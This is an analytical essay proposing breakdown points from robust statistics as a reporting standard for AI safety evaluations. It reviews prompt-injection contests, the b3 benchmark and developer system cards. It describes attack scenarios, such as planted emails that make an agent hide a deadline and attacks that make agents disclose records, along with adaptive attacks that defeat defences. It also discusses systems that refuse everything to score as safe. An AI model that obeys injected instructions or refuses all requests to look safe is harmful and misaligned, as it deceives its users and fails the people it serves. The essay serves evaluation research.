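# Breakdown points as a reporting standard for AI safety evaluations

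## What a breakdown point is, and what it would mean for an AI system

The breakdown point of a statistical method is the smallest share of its data that someone would have to corrupt to make its result useless. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how badly a few wrong values can distort an estimate. Similarly, a chatbot or an AI agent (a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code) depends on training documents, web pages, software tools and sometimes other agents, and an attacker may control only some of these. Safety evaluators routinely publish how often attacks worked. They could also publish the system's breakdown point, which would be the smallest share of these parts that an attacker had to control to make the system unsafe.

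The measurements 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 have a mean of 2.2 and a median, or middle value, of 2.2. If someone types 1,000 in place of the 2.0, the mean jumps to 201.8, while the median moves only to 2.3. A larger number in that slot would move the mean further, without limit. The mean's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad values that can ruin it in this way, is therefore 1/5. If two of the five values are replaced by enormous numbers, the median is still one of the original measurements, at most 2.4. If three are replaced, the median is itself one of the bad values, so its breakdown point is 3/5.

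David Donoho and Peter Huber put this into a formal definition in 1983. As Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state it (in slightly different notation), the breakdown point of an estimator $T$ on a dataset $x$ of $n$ values is

$$\varepsilon^*(T, x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{m : \sup_{y}\,|T(y) - T(x)| = \infty\Big\},$$

where $y$ runs over every dataset that differs from $x$ in at most $m$ values. In words: start with one corrupted value and consider every way of choosing it and everything one could put in its place. If some choice can push the estimate arbitrarily far, stop there. If none can, allow two corrupted values, then three. The first number that works, divided by $n$, is the breakdown point. Statisticians call this the replacement version, because the bad values take the place of good ones and the size of the dataset stays the same.

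As a dataset grows, the mean's breakdown point of $1/n$ shrinks towards zero and the median's approaches one half. No estimator that moves with the data can have a higher breakdown point than the median, where moving with the data means that adding 10 to every measurement adds 10 to the estimate. Davies and Gather give this maximum as $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, which is 3/5 for five values. Without that condition, a perfect score is easy to get but can be meaningless, since an estimator that always returns zero never breaks. The textbook chapter *Robust estimators* uses a slightly different convention. It defines the breakdown point as the largest fraction of corrupted values that leaves the estimate under control, so its figure for the median of five values would be 2/5. The two conventions always differ by $1/n$, which is negligible in a sample of ten thousand but is 20 percentage points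 for an agent with five tools.

### The curve behind the number

Frank Hampel coined the term "breakdown point". It appeared with a hyphen in Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, and then in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, credited Joseph Hodges's 1967 work on the "tolerance of extreme values" as the inspiration. Hampel explained there that the thesis had developed a way to calculate how an estimate responds to a very small amount of contamination, in effect the slope of a curve at its starting point. The slope is only useful if one knows how far along the curve to trust it, and the simplest guide Hampel could think of was the breakdown point, where the curve goes to infinity. As a rule of thumb, the straight-line approximation was very accurate up to about a quarter of the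 breakdown point, and usable to somewhat beyond half.

The breakdown point began as the endpoint of what statisticians call the maxbias curve, which shows the largest error that each fraction of contamination can cause. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) describes the breakdown point as the fraction at which this error becomes infinite. The whole curve gives more information than the breakdown point alone. For the median of the five measurements, the largest possible shift is 0 with no corrupted values, 0.1 with one, 0.2 with two, and unlimited with three. A single corrupted value can shift the mean without limit.

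One can read such a curve in either direction. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, fix the size of the shift first and look for the smallest fraction of the data that can produce it. If a shift of 0.2 counts as a failure, the median of the five measurements fails at 2/5 rather than 3/5. The classical definition is the limiting case where only an infinite shift counts as a failure. An earlier version of the same idea, the "δ-breakdown point", appears in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015).

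A drawback of setting a finite limit is that the breakdown point then depends on the data, whereas the classical breakdown point of the median is the same for practically any dataset of a given size. In simulations with 1,000 values, Ke and Avella Medina found that samples with more extreme values tended to have lower breakdown points. They also counted how many observations someone would have to alter to reverse the yes-or-no result of a statistical test, and found that weak effects took the fewest. A safety verdict would probably also be easier to reverse when the system only just passes.

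### Traitors among the generals

Computer scientists arrived at a similar threshold while working on a different problem. A reliable computer system may consist of several processors that must agree on something, and a faulty processor can do more harm by sending contradictory messages to different neighbours than by failing to respond. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates this with generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors. A Byzantine component is one that may behave in any way, including maliciously and in coordination with others.

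One traitor among three generals is enough to prevent agreement. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, and a loyal lieutenant must obey a loyal commander, the first must attack. By the same reasoning, if the second lieutenant is loyal and the commander orders him to retreat, he must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders.

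The argument extends to larger groups. If a procedure let six generals cope with two traitors, three generals could use it by each playing two of the six, since one traitor among the three would account for at most two among the six. But three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so no such procedure exists. Lamport and colleagues also give a procedure that works with one more general, in which the lieutenants pass on what they heard and each takes the majority. In general, agreement among $n$ parties of which $f$ are Byzantine requires $n \geq 3f + 1$. Seven parties tolerate two traitors and fail at three, so the breakdown point is 3/7. In very large groups it is just over one third.

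The limit is a third, lower than the median's limit of half, because a traitor can send different messages to different generals, while a corrupted measurement is the same number for everyone who looks at it. If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, the limit disappears, and the loyal generals can agree on an order however many traitors there are. The breakdown point therefore depends on what the attacker can do as well as on how many components the attacker controls.

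The rule does not directly apply to groups of AI agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the classical guarantees assume deterministic, checkable behaviour and a fixed, known number of traitors. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and the number of compromised agents can grow as one infects another while the system is running. This is a reason to measure where such groups fail rather than just quote the formula.

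### From data points to AI components

At least one paper has already applied the classical definition to AI evaluation. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied panels of language models that grade other models' answers. If a panel reports the average of its judges' scores, one judge returning extreme scores can shift the result by any amount, however large the panel. *RoPoLL* replaced the average with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores and has a breakdown point of one half. Judges can also go wrong without an attacker. On one set of multilingual prompts, the software could not read 33% of the outputs from the smallest of the 13 judges.

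"Any distance" assumes that the software accepts scores outside the grading scale. If it rejects them, one bad judge can shift the average only so far, and the classical definition doesn't specify how far is too far. Almost every safety score is bounded in this way because it is a percentage. Statisticians had the same difficulty with correlations, which always lie between −1 and 1. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) follows an earlier proposal and chooses a threshold, counting the measure as broken down once contamination can make two perfectly correlated variables look negatively correlated. Hampel, who had correlations in mind from the start, approved of this kind of adaptation and wrote that "different needs require different definitions."

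For an AI system the definition might run as follows. The system has $n$ components of some kind, and an attacker controls at most $m$ of them, so the compromised fraction is $m/n$. Let $s(C, a)$ be the safety score when the attacker controls the set of components $C$ and makes them send $a$. Then

$$S(m) = \min_{|C| \leq m}\;\min_{a}\; s(C, a)$$

is the worst score over every choice of components and everything they could send. Plotted against $m/n$, it is the system's robustness curve. The curve never rises, since an attacker with one more component can always leave it alone. The breakdown point at safety threshold $t$ is

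$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\{m : S(m) < t\}.$$

This is very close to Ke and Avella Medina's definition, with the permitted shift equal to the distance between the unattacked score and $t$.

Suppose an assistant answers questions from ten retrieved passages. In the worst case, it responds safely to 96% of test questions with no passage compromised, 93% with one, 84% with two and 40% with three. If the evaluator requires 90%, the breakdown point is 2/10. If the evaluator requires only 80%, it is 3/10. Because the same assistant can have different breakdown points, the figure means little unless the evaluator also states the threshold, the component, the attacker's powers and the score.

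A breakdown point is a fraction of a system's components, so it depends on what the evaluator counts as a component. If three of the ten passages come from one website, an attacker who takes over that site controls three components when the evaluator counts passages, but one when the evaluator counts sites.

The attacker's powers can matter even more. *Breakdown point in pictures*, a page in the documentation of the statistical software package pyrobustlm, fits straight lines to 200 points while replacing a growing share of the vertical values with large outliers. Huber's method, a common one, keeps its slope near the true value until about a quarter of the points are bad. Yet its worst-case breakdown point is practically zero, because a single outlier that is also extreme in the horizontal direction can ruin the fit. Both figures are correct, but the first applies to an attacker who can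 change only vertical values, and the second to one who can also change horizontal values.

Evaluators often use the attack success rate as the score. This is the share of attack trials in which the attacker reaches their goal. If the safety score is the share of trials in which the attack fails, the two add up to 100%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that published rates often measure different things, as if a medical trial compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. The rate depends partly on the attack budget, meaning the limits on the attacker, such as the number of attempts allowed. An attack that works 5% of the time on a single try works at least once in 50 independent tries about 92% of the time. The rate also depends on who or what judges success.

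The formula is also defined by the worst attack, and an evaluator can try only some attacks, so a measured breakdown point is an upper bound on the true one. How loose the bound is depends largely on whether the evaluator used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Several defences that let through few of the fixed attacks let through as many as 50% once the attacker could see the results and revise. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which calls adaptive attacks the "gold standard" of robustness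 testing, found them no stronger than ordinary ones against SmoothLLM, a defence against prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules.

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given output, so it gives a lower bound on the breakdown point. The theorem of Lamport and colleagues provides a similar guarantee. If two of seven generals are traitors, the loyal generals will still reach agreement, whatever the traitors do. But the theorem assumes that every message arrives as sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. The proof therefore does not cover an attacker who can forge the sender's name.

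## What statisticians learned about misusing the breakdown point

By 2005 statisticians had extended the breakdown point beyond averages to time series, compass directions and yes-or-no data. In *Breakdown and Groups*, published that year in the *Annals of Statistics*, Davies and Gather argued that nearly all of these extensions had dropped the condition that made the original idea work. The journal published six replies and a rejoinder with the paper. The dispute matters for AI evaluation because a safety score resembles the disputed extensions more than it resembles an average of measurements.

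### Where the limit of one half comes from

The missing condition was equivariance, which requires an estimate to move with the data. For example, an average temperature in kelvin should equal the average in Celsius plus 273.15.

This requirement alone limits the breakdown point to about one half. Hannu Oja (2005) gave a short version of the argument in one of the replies. Start with the measurements 10, 12, 11 and 13, and corrupt them in two different ways:

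- Version A raises the first two by 1,000, giving 1,010, 1,012, 11 and 13.
- Version B lowers the last two by 1,000, giving 10, 12, −989 and −987.

Every number in A is 1,000 more than its counterpart in B, so an equivariant estimate must be 1,000 higher for A than for B. At least one of the two estimates must therefore be 500 or more away from the estimate for the original data. If the shift is a million, one of them is at least half a million away. Each version corrupts only half the data, so corrupting half is always enough to move the estimate arbitrarily far. In both versions the data form two equal clusters, and however far apart these are, there is no way to tell from the numbers which cluster is uncorrupted. With five measurements, one version corrupts three and the other corrupts two, which gives the median's breakdown point of 3/5.

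David Tyler (2005) argued that a common justification for the limit, that nobody can tell good data from bad once more than half are bad, is clearly true only when there is a symmetry such as shifting. If the good values sit close together and the bad ones are scattered, a method that looks for the tightest cluster can find the good values even when 99% of the data are bad. The two-cluster argument needs an attacker who can make a convincing copy of the good data. Someone who writes fake web pages may well be able to do that, but random faults usually don't produce such a copy.

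### Perfect scores that mean nothing

Without equivariance, an estimate can reach a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible, and still be worthless. The simplest example is the constant estimator, which Oja called "stupid". Davies and Gather gave a less obvious example, in which an ordinary estimate is clipped to the range from −*n* to *n*, where *n* is the number of data points. Their version estimated the slope of a line, and Xuming He (2005) restated it for an average.

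Clipping the mean of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 to between −5 and 5 leaves it at 2.2. If someone replaces the 2.0 with 1,000, the clipped mean rises only to 5. It can never go to infinity, so by the formal definition it never breaks down. But one bad value can still push it to either end of its range, so it has the same weakness as the ordinary mean. The range widens as data accumulate, so on a large clean dataset the clipping makes no difference and the estimate settles on the right answer.

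Equivariance rules out both examples. If all five measurements go up by 1,000, the estimate should too, but the clipped mean stops at 5 and the constant doesn't move. Hampel thought the clipped example played with asymptotics, meaning it exploited what happens as datasets grow without limit. But clipping is sometimes reasonable. Davies and Gather noted that someone who already knows the range of possible answers can use it to get a breakdown point of 1.

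An AI system that refuses every request is equivalent to the constant estimator. It scores 100% for safety whatever the attacker controls, so its robustness curve never falls below any safety threshold. A closer match for the clipped mean is an assistant that works normally until one of its ten retrieved passages looks suspicious, and then refuses everything. It is useful on clean inputs, but an attacker who controls a single passage can shut it down.

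To block both, an evaluator can require a minimum level of useful performance, under attack as well as without one. Let $U(m)$ be the lowest share of legitimate requests that the system completes correctly when the attacker controls at most $m$ components, and let $u$ be the lowest share the evaluator will accept. With $S(m)$ and $t$ as before, the breakdown point becomes

$$\varepsilon_{t,u} = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\{m \geq 0 : S(m) < t \ \text{ or } \ U(m) < u\}.$$

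The system that refuses everything has $U(0) = 0$, so it fails before any attack begins and its breakdown point is 0. The easily alarmed assistant has a breakdown point of 1/10. If the evaluator checked usefulness only on clean inputs, the first system would fail the check and the second would pass.

The Byzantine generals' limit of one third depends on a similar condition, that loyal lieutenants must obey a loyal commander. Without it, they could agree in advance always to retreat, and no number of traitors could stop them.

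Requiring a minimum level of usefulness excludes worthless systems, but it doesn't show how high a breakdown point could go. Davies and Gather knew of no case without equivariance in which someone could prove that the best reasonable method had a breakdown point below 1. An evaluator who finds that an assistant breaks down at 3/10 will therefore usually have no theoretical maximum to compare that figure with, and can only compare it with the breakdown points of other assistants.

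### Pass/fail results have no natural breaking point

Safety evaluations mostly produce pass/fail data, and the standard model for the number of passes is the binomial distribution. Davies and Gather cite a proof in Ruckstuhl and Welsh's *Robust fitting of the binomial model* (2001) that a breakdown point of 1 is attainable for this model. Adding a constant such as 10 makes no sense for pass/fail data, so the natural symmetry is to swap the labels, which turns passes into failures and an estimated rate of 90% into 10%. Swapping twice restores the original data, whereas repeated shifts move the data further each time, so the two-cluster argument no longer works. For example, an estimator that always returns 50% satisfies the symmetry, because a swap leaves 50% unchanged, and it never breaks down.

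For a bounded safety score, there is little alternative to defining breakdown by a finite threshold, such as a pass rate of 80%. Davies and Gather warned, however, that "the simplicity would be lost" if some large number took the place of infinity.

How much the choice of failure threshold matters depends on the shape of the curve. Davies and Gather (2005) showed this with two small experiments in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*. In the first, they took 20 values scattered around zero and moved them about 200 units to the right, one at a time. The median was still near zero after nine moves and about 100 after the tenth, so a threshold of 10 would give the same breakdown point as a threshold of 90. In the second, they altered 20 points on a graph and tracked the rank correlation, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how consistently two quantities rise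 together. It started at −0.332 and reached 0.278 after three changes, 0.878 after nine and 1 after fourteen. The correlation never seemed to collapse, and each value was reasonable for the data at that step. On a curve like this, the choice of threshold largely determines the breakdown point.

A pass rate behaves like the correlation if the attacker can only change individual results. When 90 of 100 trials pass, each pass changed to a fail lowers the rate by one percentage point, so it takes 11 changes to get below 80% and 41 to get below 50%. A system under attack may fail more suddenly. The assistant in the earlier example scored 84% with two compromised passages and 40% with three, so any threshold from 41% to 84% gives a breakdown point of 3/10. A single breakdown point is much more informative for a system that drops suddenly like this than for one that declines steadily.

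One formal way to avoid choosing a threshold is to redefine distance so that a forbidden value lies infinitely far away, which Davies and Gather showed is possible. For a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, one could measure differences in $1/s$, which grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero. The system would then break down only when an attacker could push its score arbitrarily close to zero. But an evaluator would hardly want this definition, because an assistant that behaved unsafely in 90% of cases would not yet have broken down. The rejoinder left the question of whether such definitions are sensible to be decided case by case.

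The breakdown point of a bounded estimate can have a maximum if the problem has the right symmetry. *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"* (Davies and Gather, 2006) derives a maximum of one half for compass directions by counting an estimate as broken once it no longer has a defined value. If someone reverses half of a set of arrows that all point the same way, no rule that treats all directions alike can give them an average direction. Safety scores have no obvious equivalent of this symmetry, because safe and unsafe are not interchangeable.

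The breakdown point can also depend on the dataset. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give the example of eleven measurements, five of which equal 1.3. They measure spread with the median absolute deviation, a standard robust measure that takes the median distance from the median. Changing one more value to 1.3 makes most of the values identical, which reduces the estimated spread to zero, so the breakdown point is 1/11. Without repeated values it would be 5/11. Pass/fail data consist almost entirely of repeated values, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a breakdown point calculated for continuous measurements applies to them.

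Statisticians who study rankings, which are also bounded, report the whole curve. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) uses a "breakdown function", which gives the smallest contamination needed for each size of shift in the consensus ranking. When voters were almost indifferent between the options, a small amount of contamination was enough to reverse the consensus completely. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) applies the same function to votes spread across a network of computers, some of which are corrupted.

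### The spirit and the letter

Xuming He agreed that equivariance mattered but thought "it is better to remember the spirit, not the letter" of any definition. In spirit, a method has broken down once its result is "totally uninformative or unusable". A claimed breakdown point of 1 is therefore a reason to suspect that someone has misapplied the idea. Xuming He suggested counting a method that sorts cases into classes as broken when it does no better than a random guess.

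An earlier result shows that an estimator can have the highest possible breakdown point and still be ruined by a few outliers. In *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) studied logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. They proved that adding outliers can never drive its estimates to infinity, so by that definition its breakdown point is 1. However, a handful of badly placed outliers can pull the estimated effects of all the predictors towards zero, and the model then ignores its inputs. In a classic medical dataset of 39 observations, adding one extreme, misclassified point brought the share of correct classifications close to 50%. Croux and colleagues add that this failure is harder to detect because the standard errors, which are normally a sign of an unreliable estimate when they are very large, don't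 grow without limit.

The random-guess criterion would suit a monitor that labels an AI agent's actions as safe or harmful. Evaluators can't adjust it to make a product look better, but it is a very low bar, since a monitor that was right 55% of the time on a balanced test would not count as broken.

Xuming He answered "Usually not" to the question of whether one should aim for the highest possible breakdown point, because it has to be balanced against other qualities. Tyler gave the example of estimators that ignore any value beyond a certain distance from the centre. Widening that distance makes such an estimator behave more like the mean, but also raises its breakdown point towards one half. Extreme values still fall outside the limit and have no effect, but moderately wrong ones now fall inside it and shift the estimate. An AI defence tuned only to raise its breakdown point could have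 the same fault, withstanding a large compromised fraction but losing a lot of performance when even a small fraction is compromised.

Marc Genton and André Lucas (2005) tried to repair the definition by proposing that an estimate has broken down when it no longer carries information about the clean data. In some models of a time series, each value is roughly a fixed multiple, between −1 and 1, of the one before. A single enormous outlier pushes the usual estimate of that multiple to zero. Zero is an ordinary value in the middle of the range, but the estimate has broken down because it would be zero whatever the clean data were. The clipped mean also breaks down under this definition, since one huge value pins it to the end of its range. Genton and Lucas acknowledged that users would have to specify which clean datasets were possible, and that contrived counterexamples remained.

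In the rejoinder, Davies and Gather exploited that last weakness. They added a tiny term that depended on all the data to the clipped estimate. The output then varied with the clean values again, so the estimate regained its perfect score. An AI system could pass in the same way by refusing every request in slightly different words, so the usefulness condition has to measure completed tasks, not just whether the outputs change with the inputs.

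They also objected that an uninformative answer is not always disastrous. An insurer required to assume that every man lives to 75 would feel the effect, but one required to assume 65 would be ruined. They cared about how wrong the answer was, but the rival definition gives both constants a breakdown point of 0.

Xuming He had hoped that every statistician would one day have their own notion of breakdown, and Davies and Gather thought this dangerous. They asked that any new definition be precise, apply to a whole family of methods so that people could compare them, and take no more than about sixty seconds to understand. They said that every example they knew of breakdown without equivariance had some flaw, but conceded that they had not proved the idea meaningless. Where no good definition existed, they suggested comparing methods directly by how far contamination moved their results, which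 "may prove more useful" than extending the breakdown point to cases it did not suit. For AI systems, this would mean comparing robustness curves at the same compromised fraction, without having to decide where either system breaks.

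## What AI safety evaluations report today

Comparing AI systems at the same compromised fraction requires tests that vary that fraction. Some of the largest public tests of AI agents in 2025 varied other things, mainly the wording of the attack and the number of attempts. The organisers usually reported an attack success rate, and sometimes a curve showing how much an attacker gains by trying again.

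### Two public contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in attacking AI agents, which the security company Gray Swan ran in spring 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute as its main sponsor and judging partner. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break their own rules in 44 scenarios. The agents were built on 22 language models, whose names the organisers hid. In one scenario, the attacker had to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. In another, the attacker had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun for a user identified to it as 14. Software judged the attacks first, and human experts ruled on appeals. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

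Gray Swan (2025) ranked 22 models by dividing successful attacks by total chats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning mode on had the lowest rate, 1.47% (1,613 of 110,089), and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, 6.49% (4,951 of 76,228). But participants got every model to produce every type of forbidden behaviour, so counting the types produced would give all the models the same score.

The paper reports that an average of 5.7% of attacks succeeded when attackers typed directly into the chat, and 27.1% when they used indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in something like a log file. The average for both together was 12.7%. This is higher than the other results suggest, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%, and no model in Gray Swan's ranking exceeded 6.49%. The averages must be based on a different way of counting or weighting the attempts.

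The most quoted finding, that most agents broke nearly all their policies within 10 to 100 queries, comes from a follow-up test. The researchers selected 4,700 strong attacks from the contest and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not taken part. One query broke between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries broke close to 100% for most models. At the contest's lowest success rate of 1.47% per attempt, ten independent tries would succeed at least once only about 14% of the time. Success rose much faster with additional queries in the follow-up, probably because every attack in the set had already worked on some model. The follow-up results apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks, which is realistic once such collections circulate, but most contestants had to invent theirs.

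Gray Swan later ran a contest only on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker has written part of a fake marketing email in the inbox. The attack works if the assistant marks an email about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened, so attacks the user would have noticed did not count.

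Attackers could see the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. However, each attacker controlled only a fixed part of one email, file or web page, so the bound doesn't cover someone who controls several sources. It also doesn't cover someone who finds better attacks than the contestants did.

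Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting the many attempts that participants abandoned after seeing the agent's reply. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The overall success rate is therefore 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts, a fourfold difference. Counting all attempts is probably fairer to the models, since an attacker who sees that an attack has failed has still used up a try.

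One model can have several quite different scores. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts, but they broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35%. The organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, and 2.5% of these worked on Opus. The ranking of models also depends partly on which attacks an evaluator uses. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest attack success rate in the contest, but 45% of the rerun attacks worked on it, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

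For each model, Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successful attacks against the number of attempts. The lines are roughly straight, which means that the success rate stayed about the same throughout, and Dziemian (2026) stressed in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that there was no sign of a plateau. Where a line is straight, it adds little to the overall success rate, but some of the lines bend. Attacks on several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, began to succeed more often somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. A test that stopped after 4,000 attempts would have made these models look safer.

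Gray Swan has since repeated the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) dates the first round to the last quarter of 2025 and lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The plan was to design new scenarios each time, which stops developers from training their models on the test, but a lower rate in a later round could then reflect scenarios that are harder for the attacker, safer models, or both.

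### One average for thousands of responses

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) introduces b3, a benchmark that tests the language model inside an agent instead of the whole agent. Its tests use threat snapshots, which record everything the model would see at the moment of an attack, with a gap for the attacker's text. For a coding assistant, a snapshot might contain the user's request, the project's files and one file that the attacker has altered.

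The benchmark has ten agents, each with three levels of defence. At the lowest level, the model has only minimal security instructions. The second level has stricter instructions and, in some cases, additional harmless text around the attack. The third uses the minimal instructions again but also has the same model judge the output. To collect attacks, the researchers set up an online game in which 947 people tried to beat the agents. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, and the researchers kept the best 210.

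Each agent has 21 of these attacks. A model faces all 21 at each level of defence, five times over, because it may respond differently each time. That makes 3,150 responses per model. Each response gets a score $v$ between 0 and 1 for how fully the attacker reached the goal, and the headline figure is the average,

$$V = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\;\frac{1}{21}\sum_{a}\;\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} v_k(a, i),$$

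where $i$ runs over the 30 combinations of agent and defence level, $a$ over the attacks for that agent and $k$ over the repetitions. Bazinska and colleagues publish it with a 95% confidence interval. In their test of 34 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure, and Kimi K2 Thinking was the best of the models with downloadable weights, with a score of 0.34.

A score of 0.34 could mean that about a third of the attacks always work completely and the rest never do, or that every attack gets about a third of the way to its goal. The difference matters to an attacker, who in the first case only needs to find one attack that works and keep using it. A breakdown point is calculated from the worst attack, whereas $V$ is an average over all attacks. The average seems adequate for ranking models, since their order stayed the same when Bazinska and colleagues changed how they combined the snapshots.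 It is less suitable for judging how close any one model is to failing.

Results also depend heavily on the strength of the attacks. The 210 chosen attacks had an average score of 0.56 across models, compared with 0.18 for the weaker ones that the researchers released publicly. Someone who tested a model only with the public set could easily conclude that it was about three times as secure as it would appear on the full benchmark.

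Bazinska and colleagues left usefulness out of the b3 score and advise developers to check it separately. A model that refused every request would therefore do very well on most of b3, as the constant estimator does on the classical breakdown point. They also point out that a threat snapshot starts with the poisoned document already in front of the model, so it doesn't measure how likely the agent was to retrieve that document. If an attacker's documents turn up in 10% of conversations and the attack then works 34% of the time, the overall risk is 3.4%. If the attacker publishes enough documents to reach half of all conversations, the risk rises to 17%, but the model's b3 score is still 0.34.

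### What developers publish

AI companies release each major model with a system card, a long document that describes the model and its safety tests. Prompt injection now often has its own section. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one in its chapter on robustness, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists one in Anthropic's November 2026 card.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported separate success rates by the kind of software the agent was using, the number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the agent operated a graphical interface with reasoning switched on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

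These figures don't fit the simple formula for repeated tries. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten tries about 86% of the time, and almost certainly within 200. Yet about a fifth of cases withstood 200 attempts. Some cases were probably easy to break, while others resisted nearly everything. The single-attempt rate hides this variation, so an evaluator who used it to predict the result of 200 attempts would have overestimated the attacker's success.

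The zero for coding is also uncertain. If it comes from 200 independent attempts in total, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence. A rate that high would be a serious weakness in an agent that reads thousands of files a day.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had the best result to date on an external prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), the card also gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, was 2.09%. Reports of such rates need to specify what the percentage counts. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, 200 attempts produce about 0.8 successes per scenario on average, and an attacker has a fair chance in many scenarios.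 If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the attacker would almost always fail.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". This comparison helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but not how many untrusted web pages the agent should be allowed to read at once.

### Trying again and controlling more

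The number of attempts and the compromised fraction measure different aspects of what an attacker can do. If an attacker rewrites one document 200 times, the agent still reads everything else as its owner intended. An attacker who controls 200 documents can make them confirm each other or crowd out the genuine ones.

Let $A(m, k)$ be the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when the attacker controls $m$ components. The indirect prompt injection contest and b3 both used a single point of entry, so in effect they covered only $m = 1$. A robustness curve instead holds $k$ fixed and increases $m$, so it requires values such as $A(2, 1)$, which can't be determined from any amount of data on $A(1, k)$.

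Suppose two assistants each answer questions from ten retrieved passages. The first relies on whichever passage seems most relevant. The second accepts a claim only if most of the passages support it, though an injected instruction occasionally makes it skip this check. With one compromised passage, each assistant gives an unsafe answer 2% of the time. With three, the first does so 40% of the time and the second still 2%. If the first meets a 90% safety threshold with up to two compromised passages and the second meets it with up to five, their breakdown points are 3/10 and 6/10. Yet both would receive the same score in a contest where attackers could alter only one passage.

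The second assistant's advantage depends on the attacker having few tries. If the attacker made 100 independent attempts with one passage, each assistant would have about an 87% chance of failing at least once. An evaluator who counted that as a failure would put both breakdown points at 1/10.

Whether attempts or components matter more depends on how the system is used. A poisoned web page that thousands of agents read gives its author thousands of attempts for almost no extra effort. These attempts are not independent, because the text is the same each time, but a page that has worked once is likely to work again. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model and reran them on the same model, and at least half succeeded. Someone attacking one company's internal assistant may have only a few chances before an employee notices, so the number of documents the attacker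 can plant could matter more.

The defences differ as well. A company can limit repeated attempts by blocking an account after several failures or by having a person review suspicious requests. Neither does much against an attacker who controls half the sources and needs only one try. The company could counter that attacker by requiring agreement between independent sources, but this does little to stop someone who keeps trying until the agent skips the check.

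For some attacks, the compromised fraction adds no information. In the chat attacks of the spring 2025 contest, the attacker was the conversation's only user, so the fraction was always 1/1 and could not be varied to produce a curve. The fraction is useful when an agent uses several components of the same kind, such as passages, tools or other agents.

### An older habit of publishing curves

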